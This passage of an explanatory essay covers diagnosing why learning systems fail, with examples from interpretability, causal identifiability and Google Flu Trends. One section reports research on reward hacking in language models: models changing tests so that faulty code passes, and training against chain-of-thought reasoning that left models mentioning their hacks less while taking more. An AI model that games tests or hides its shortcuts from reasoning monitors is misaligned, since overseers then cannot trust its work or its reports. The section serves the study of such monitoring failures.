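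The same applies to tests of a trained model. Removing the guardrails separates the careful agent from the other two, just as moving the coin in CoinRun showed that an agent had learned to go right. A random sample of real tasks would also show how often a model fails on them, as long as it doesn't behave differently when tested. This does not identify how the model would behave in every possible interaction, but most decisions require much less than that.

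### Looking inside the model

Measuring a model's internal activity can distinguish models that give the same answers, but interpreting that activity raises its own identification problem. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a small network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then looked for every explanation that met the usual standards.

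One method is to find a circuit, a part of the network that gives the right answers by itself, and then assign a logical operation to each neuron in it. The researchers found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of about 536 valid interpretations each. Another method is to start with an algorithm, such as "A or B, but not both", and look for neurons that correspond to its steps. The match is perfect if changing those neurons always has the same effect as changing the steps. The researchers tested only two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

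Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to four tasks. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

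These counts probably overstate the disagreement. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from added noise, so each neuron's behaviour fits many logical operations. Some of the 85 circuits could also be redundant routes within the network, in which case they aren't competing explanations. But Méloux and colleagues are right that researchers who expect the problem to disappear in large models need to show why it would.

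Different explanations can also fit the same behaviour in a language model. Researchers often change a model's behaviour by adding a steering vector, a list of numbers that shifts its internal activity in a chosen direction. *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that many different vectors have indistinguishable effects on behaviour. In its experiments, altering a vector in a perpendicular direction preserved 95–100% of the effect. A vector that makes a model more honest is therefore not necessarily the model's own representation of honesty.

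Méloux and colleagues note that someone who only wants to predict or control a model may not need a unique explanation. Suppose researchers have a hundred valid explanations of the agent that crosses the lava, and all of them predict that it will take the shortcut when there are no guardrails. The researchers don't need to know which explanation is correct to make that prediction, even if the explanations disagree about which neurons are responsible. If the explanations make different predictions, researchers can test them by running the agent on a layout without guardrails or changing the neurons in question. They can do this as often as they like, which the hospital could not do with its old sepsis records. The harder cases are situations that researchers can't reproduce or haven't thought of, because there they have to rely on whichever explanation they chose.

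## How to tell why a learning system failed

When a learning system gives wrong answers, its owner has to decide what to pay for next. More records, a larger model or longer training won't help if the target is unidentified, but a new experiment may be unnecessary if the existing records already contain the answer. These checks help distinguish the two cases, starting with the cheapest.

| Check | Too little data | Poor model or training | Unidentified target |
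|---|---|---|---|
| State the target and look for two hypotheses that fit equally well but give different answers | The two give the data slightly different probabilities | One fits clearly better, but the system hasn't found it | Both give every dataset the same probability |
| Plot error against the number of records | Keeps falling | Levels off | Levels off for the target, even if predictions improve |
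| Plot error against model size and computing power | Changes little or gets worse | Falls | Levels off for the target |
| Retrain with different random seeds | Answers vary, but less as records accumulate | Answers vary or share an error | Answers vary, or agree because training favours one |
| Try the method on simulated data with known answers | Succeeds with enough records | Fails where another method succeeds | Every method fails under some hypothesis |
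| Add a new measurement or a small randomised sample | Helps about as much as other extra records | Confirms an answer the old records supported | Rules out answers the old records allowed |
| Compare with a measure that nobody optimised | The gap between the measures shrinks with more data | Both measures are poor | The optimised measure looks good and the other doesn't |

Any of these symptoms can have another cause, so it helps to know how each check goes wrong.

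### Naming the target and a rival

The infection survey identified the share of people who would test positive but not the prevalence, so whether the data were good enough depends on which of the two the authority wanted. When people argue because they have different targets in mind, writing down the target often ends the argument.

We can look for a rival hypothesis by taking one that fits the data, changing its answer, and checking whether some unrecorded quantity could change to compensate. In the survey, we can raise the prevalence from 5% to 10% and then solve for a test accuracy that keeps the positive rate at 14%. Finding two hypotheses that fit the same data but give different answers proves that the target is unidentified under the stated assumptions, whatever the other checks find. The rival might still depend on a possibility that the assumptions should have excluded, such as a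 worthless test.

Failing to find a rival is much weaker evidence, because the right one may not have occurred to anyone. People can also make the opposite mistake of treating an unsolved question as unanswerable, which would have been easy to do with the elliptic-curve seeds.

A language model can quickly suggest rival explanations, but McCormick warns of "narrative collapse", in which a model turns competing explanations into one fluent story. A list of causes prevents this only if it also shows which explanations conflict, what each one assumes, and what evidence would separate them. McCormick acknowledges that it is an open question how often current models collapse explanations this way.

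### What a flat error curve can mean

A flat error curve alone does not prove that a target is unidentified. Suppose the true prevalence is 10% and we estimate it using the test with 51% sensitivity and specificity. If we replace estimates below 0% or above 100% with the nearest possible value, the average errors are as follows.

| Number of tests | Average error in prevalence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 46 points |
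| 100 | 44 points |
| 1,000 | 31 points |
| 10,000 | 14 points |
| 1 million | 2 points |

Someone who stopped at 100 tests would see almost no improvement from ten times as much data and might give up on a target that the data do identify. A curve can also level off because the model is too simple, the new records duplicate old ones, or the outcome is unpredictable. Nobody can predict the tosses of a fair coin correctly more than half the time on average, but enough tosses will still show that the coin is fair.

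Developers also often plot a system's error in predicting new records instead of its error in estimating the target. They may have no record of the target to compare against. In the infection survey, predictions of the next test result would become as good as possible while the estimate of prevalence stayed wrong. To plot the error in estimating the target, developers need simulated data or a sample of cases with known true answers.

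Even a comparison with the truth can be hard to interpret. In the Facebook experiments, some evidence suggested that the errors came from missing information, and some suggested that they came from the choice of method. Retraining with different seeds can also be hard to interpret. Models can disagree because they have too little data, and the pea-plant networks mostly agreed on an answer that their data did not determine.

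### Pictures that contain the answer

Extra computing power can also fail to help when the input contains the answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception questions than with questions about text and symbols.

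The failure did not come from missing information about the mugs. The questions came in families of an original and three close variants. Four people tried each original without a calculator or web search, and the researchers kept it only if at least three got it right. They also removed families with ambiguous questions or wrong reference answers. People answered 90.8% of the remaining originals correctly, and the researchers attributed every wrong answer to human error.

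The best five models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, so they could usually find the answer, but they didn't find it consistently. Kelly and colleagues collected six answers to each question and calculated the chance that four answers drawn from the six would all be right. A model that is right every time on three questions in a family of four, and five times out of six on the fourth, has a single-try accuracy of 96%. But only 5 of the 15 ways to draw four answers to the fourth question avoid the wrong one, so its chance of getting the whole family right is one third. On this stricter measure, the best five models averaged 85.8%.

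All five models got at least one answer right in every question family when given four tries per question. This alone would be weak evidence that a model can do the task, because someone guessing on yes-or-no questions would almost certainly get at least one of 16 right. The high single-try accuracy is better evidence.

Reasoning probably helps so little because the model loses a detail before the reasoning begins. A model first converts a picture into numbers, and if those numbers omit the steam above a mug, longer reasoning can't recover it. The answer is then identified from the picture but not from the numbers, just as the three-town survey became less useful when the authority deleted the towns' names. A simple test would be to enlarge the relevant part of the picture. If the model then answers correctly, it failed earlier because the detail was lost, not because it reasoned too little.

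*HumanSightBench* (2026) found similar weaknesses with 2,876 questions about pictures, after checking that the pictures contained the evidence needed to answer. But the 73% figure does not describe errors in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a group of earlier models had got wrong, and 58% of the final questions came with pictures.

### Searching for a rival by computer

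For a complicated model, finding two equivalent hypotheses by hand may be impractical. Witty, Jensen and Mansinghka (2021), in *SBI*, describe a way to make a computer look for them. The name stands for simulation-based identifiability. The user writes a program that can generate systems consistent with the assumptions, and the test then works as follows:

1. Draw a system at random and use it to simulate a dataset.
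2. Fit two copies of the model to that dataset, while rewarding them for giving different answers.
3. Repeat with other datasets and systems, and test whether the two answers usually stay within a chosen distance of each other.

The fitting procedure maximises

log P₁(data) + log P₂(data) + λ|Q₁ − Q₂|,

where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that the copies give the data, Q₁ and Q₂ are their answers, and λ sets the reward for disagreement. In the infection survey, with sensitivity and specificity assumed to lie between 90% and 100%, one copy could move to a prevalence of 4.4% and the other to 15.6% without fitting any worse. The gap of about 11 points would be the same for any number of tests.

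If the test's accuracy is known, moving an answer away from the best estimate makes the fit worse. In a simple case, a move of distance d lowers log P by about n·d²/(2s²), where n is the number of records and s measures the noise in each one. The best compromise between fit and disagreement leaves a gap of 2λs²/n, so ten times as many records shrink the gap tenfold. Running the search at several sample sizes therefore helps distinguish a lack of data from a lack of identification.

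Witty and colleagues tried the method on seven common research designs. For each design, they used one version with straight-line relationships and another in which the outcome could follow a flexible curve. They simulated 100 systems for each version and 50 datasets of 1,000 records for each system. The table gives the average gap between the two estimated effects; the researchers allowed a difference of up to 0.1.

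| Design | Gap with straight lines | Gap with flexible curves |
|---|---|---|
| No confounder | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Hidden confounder | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Recorded confounder | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Front door | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Instrument | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Hidden confounder shared by everyone in a group | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Treatment decided by a threshold | 0.00 | 1.1 |

The verdict was right for all 14 versions. The last row shows how much can depend on an assumption. Suppose everybody over 65 gets a drug and nobody younger does. If health changes with age along a straight line, we can extend the line for untreated people past 65 to find how older people would have done without the drug. If the line can curve, many different extensions fit the same records.

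Two older search methods were right on only three and four of the 14 versions. In every error, the method failed to settle on one answer, so an identified effect was classified as unidentified. The new method also failed on some individual runs. With a straight-line instrument, where the effect is identified, 14 of 5,000 runs ended with a gap above 0.1.

A search can also miss a rival that exists, so a small gap doesn't prove that the effect is identifiable. Witty and colleagues guarantee the right verdict only with unlimited simulations and perfect optimisation. Their test also takes the user's assumptions as given. It can show that an instrument would identify the effect if it were connected with the outcome only through the treatment, but it can't show that a real voucher scheme meets this condition.

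### Searching for an estimator

Bynum, Ranganath and Cho (2026), in *Computational Identifiability*, approach the problem from the other side. They have a computer look for a method that gets the answer right, and call the target identifiable if the search succeeds. More precisely, a target Θ is ε-δ-identifiable if some estimator φ in a chosen class satisfies

P(|Θ − φ(data)| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ,

where both the system and its data are drawn at random from a simulator. With ε = 2 and δ = 0.1, for example, the estimate has to fall within two points of the truth at least 90% of the time.

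Bynum and colleagues look for such an estimator by training a neural network on thousands of simulated datasets with known answers. They test it on new ones and plot the share of estimates that fall within ε of the true answer, for each possible ε. The network also estimates its own uncertainty, which gives a second version of the curve that doesn't need the true answers. The two versions agreed well in an experiment where the training and test data came from the same simulator.

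Unlike the classical definition, this one applies to small samples and mixtures of data. One experiment varied the share of records that came from an intervention, in a setting where a hidden confounder affected both a treatment and its outcome. Adding interventional records helped a lot, especially when confounding was strong, but using only interventional records was worse than using none. The question was what would happen if everyone's usual treatment rose by one. The interventions had set the treatment to values between −1 and 1, so those records alone didn't show what treatment people usually have.

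In another experiment, a hidden variable changed how strongly each person responded to a treatment. The network could use ordinary records to estimate the average effect for people with the same recorded characteristics. But to estimate the effect for a particular person, it needed simulated records of that person under the opposite treatment, which nobody can collect in real life. Records of a different person with the same characteristics under the opposite treatment didn't help.

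The verdict here also depended on the network. With the same kind of data, one design had an R-squared of 0.47 and another 0.89. Increasing the dataset from 100 records to 1,000 sometimes made estimates of a particular person's effect substantially worse. This was a failure of the search, because an ideal estimator could ignore any records it didn't need. A user who trusted the verdict might wrongly conclude that the larger dataset contained less information about the effect.

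The definition can also count a quantity as identifiable because of the simulator's mix of cases rather than the data. Suppose the simulator generates hypothesis A, with a prevalence of 5%, in 95% of cases and hypothesis B, with a prevalence of 10%, in the rest. A network that ignored the survey and always answered 5% would be right 95% of the time, so the prevalence would count as identifiable with δ = 0.05. With equal shares of A and B, no network could be within two points more than half the time. Running the search again with a different mixture, or with the data removed, would expose the problem.

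Each method's positive finding is therefore more useful, because a search that finds nothing may just have been a bad search. If Witty's search produces two models that fit equally well, a researcher can check the pair by hand. If Bynum's search produces an accurate estimator, and removing the data makes it fail, that is good evidence that the data are sufficient for systems like the simulated ones.

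### Negative controls and small experiments

A negative control can sometimes show whether a real dataset contains a hidden confounder, which simulations can't do. A negative control is an outcome that the treatment can't affect but the suspected confounder probably affects. If treated and untreated people differ on this outcome, something other than the treatment must explain the difference.

In the supplement example, people who looked after their health were more likely both to take the supplement and to be well. Suppose 80% of these people always wear a seat belt, compared with 40% of the others. Since 75% of takers and 25% of non-takers look after their health, 70% of takers and 50% of non-takers always wear a seat belt. Taking the supplement can't affect seat belt use, so the 20-point gap reveals the hidden difference between the groups.

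Subtracting this gap from the raw 36-point difference in wellness gives the true effect of 16 only because looking after one's health happens to raise wellness and seat-belt use by the same 40 points. If the seat-belt rates were instead 70% among people who look after their health and 50% among those who don't, the gap would be 10 points and the subtraction would give 26. If the hidden cause had no influence on seat belts, there would be no gap and the bias would go unnoticed. A negative control can therefore show that there is a problem, but measuring the bias or ruling it out takes further assumptions.

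Jackson and colleagues used this idea in *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors* (2006). Before the flu season, when there was little flu to prevent, vaccinated older people died at 0.39 times the rate of unvaccinated people. The vaccinated people must have been healthier to start with, perhaps because people close to death were less likely to get vaccinated. The ratio of 0.56 during the season is therefore not good evidence that the vaccine prevented nearly half of all deaths.

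A small randomised sample gives more direct evidence. If the supplement's makers assigned 400 people by coin flip to take it or not, the estimated effect would have a typical error of about five points. That is small enough to distinguish an effect of 16 points from one of 36, which the original survey might not be able to do even with a million respondents. The small sample could still mislead if its members were unusual or took the supplement differently from ordinary buyers.

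### When training changes the evidence

A measure can also stop being informative because training has acted on it, which is Goodhart's law applied to diagnosis. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check whether a model is reward hacking, meaning that it earns a reward through a shortcut, such as changing a test so that faulty code passes.

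During training at Google, a penalty for shortcuts accidentally reached the written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the effect in a small run that was not part of any production model (quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*).

| | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words associated with hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
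| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | Up from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Hacking words may have become less frequent in the reasoning because the model took fewer shortcuts or because it mentioned them less. Someone who read only the reasoning might have concluded that shortcuts were becoming rare. Checking the solutions helps distinguish between the two explanations, and here it suggested that the model was mentioning shortcuts less rather than taking fewer. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as the features, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common.

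In a comparable run that Google also examined, the penalty did not depend on the model's reasoning, and the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. This is evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, but the comparison is between individual runs, and the features of the solutions are only a proxy for hacking.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* shows that Anthropic made the same mistake as Google ("CoT" means chain of thought, the written reasoning). Redwood Research points out that people might mistake a model's bad behavior for an accident because the reasoning looks innocent. Later models that learn from such reasoning could inherit the habit. The damage to Anthropic's safety case was limited because its risk report did not rely much on the reasoning being readable.

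The obvious precaution is to keep at least one measure out of training. This is difficult because developers who repeatedly choose the version that scores best on the reserved measure are also optimising for it, though more slowly.

### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends shows how these checks work together. Google launched the service in 2008 to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. The CDC already published this figure, but with a delay of a week or two. Google's researchers compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 past CDC figures and built a model from the 45 terms that matched those figures best.

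Google Flu Trends underestimated the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic. Google revised the model, which then began to overestimate flu. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) reports that the model's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. At one point in the winter of 2012–13, they were more than double the CDC's figure.

There are at least two targets, the CDC figure and the number of people who are ill. Search counts don't determine the second, just as positive tests didn't determine prevalence, because searches by well people act like false positives. Here are two explanations, with invented numbers, for the same rise in searches.

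| | Ordinary week | More illness | More searching by well people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who are ill | 2% | 5.4% | 2% |
| Ill people who search | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Well people who search | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| All people who search | 1.58% | 2.56% | 2.56% |
| Searchers who are ill | 38% | 63% | 23% |

Google already had an enormous number of searches, and more would not help. But asking 100 randomly chosen searchers whether they were ill would easily show whether 63% or 23% of searchers were ill, as long as most of the 100 replied. A negative control might also have helped. If Americans suddenly began searching for a disease that was in the news but had not reached the country, Google would know that well people were searching more.

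The 2009 failure had a different cause. Lazer and colleagues describe the original model as part flu detector, part winter detector. Flu and winter had coincided in the past data, so a term that tracked winter could look as useful as one that tracked flu. Google's researchers had to remove terms about high school basketball for this reason. The pandemic began in spring, which separated flu from winter, much as moving the coin separated "get the coin" from "go right". The data also covered too few winters to choose reliably among so many candidate terms.

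People still disagree about what caused the later overestimates. Google blamed heavy news coverage of flu, which could have led healthy people to search for it. Lazer and colleagues reply that a single season's panic can't explain two years of high estimates, and that earlier panics hadn't caused similar errors. They think changes to Google's search engine are a more likely cause. In 2011 it began to suggest additional search terms, and in 2012 it began to show possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms. Either change could have increased flu searches even if the number of flu cases hadn't risen.

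The persistence of the errors is good evidence against news coverage as the only cause, but the total number of searches can't show how much news coverage and search suggestions each contributed. Both explanations fit the last column of the table, and even a survey of searchers' health would not separate them, because under both the extra searchers are well. Google could have measured the effect of the suggestions by hiding them from a random group of users and comparing how often that group and other users searched for flu.

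The CDC figure was much easier to recover. Lazer and colleagues found that a simple projection from CDC reports a couple of weeks old had an average error about a third lower than Google Flu Trends did. Combining the two cut the error by about half. In *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (2019), Kandula and Shaman corrected each estimate with Google's and the CDC's figures from the previous three weeks. This reduced the squared error by 44% overall and by 80% in the bad season of 2012–13.

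For this target, most of the large errors came from failing to use available data. Recent CDC figures can correct the search-based estimates without revealing why people searched, because they show how far off those estimates have been. This correction would be least reliable just after another change in the search engine or a sudden burst of news, before new CDC figures had arrived.
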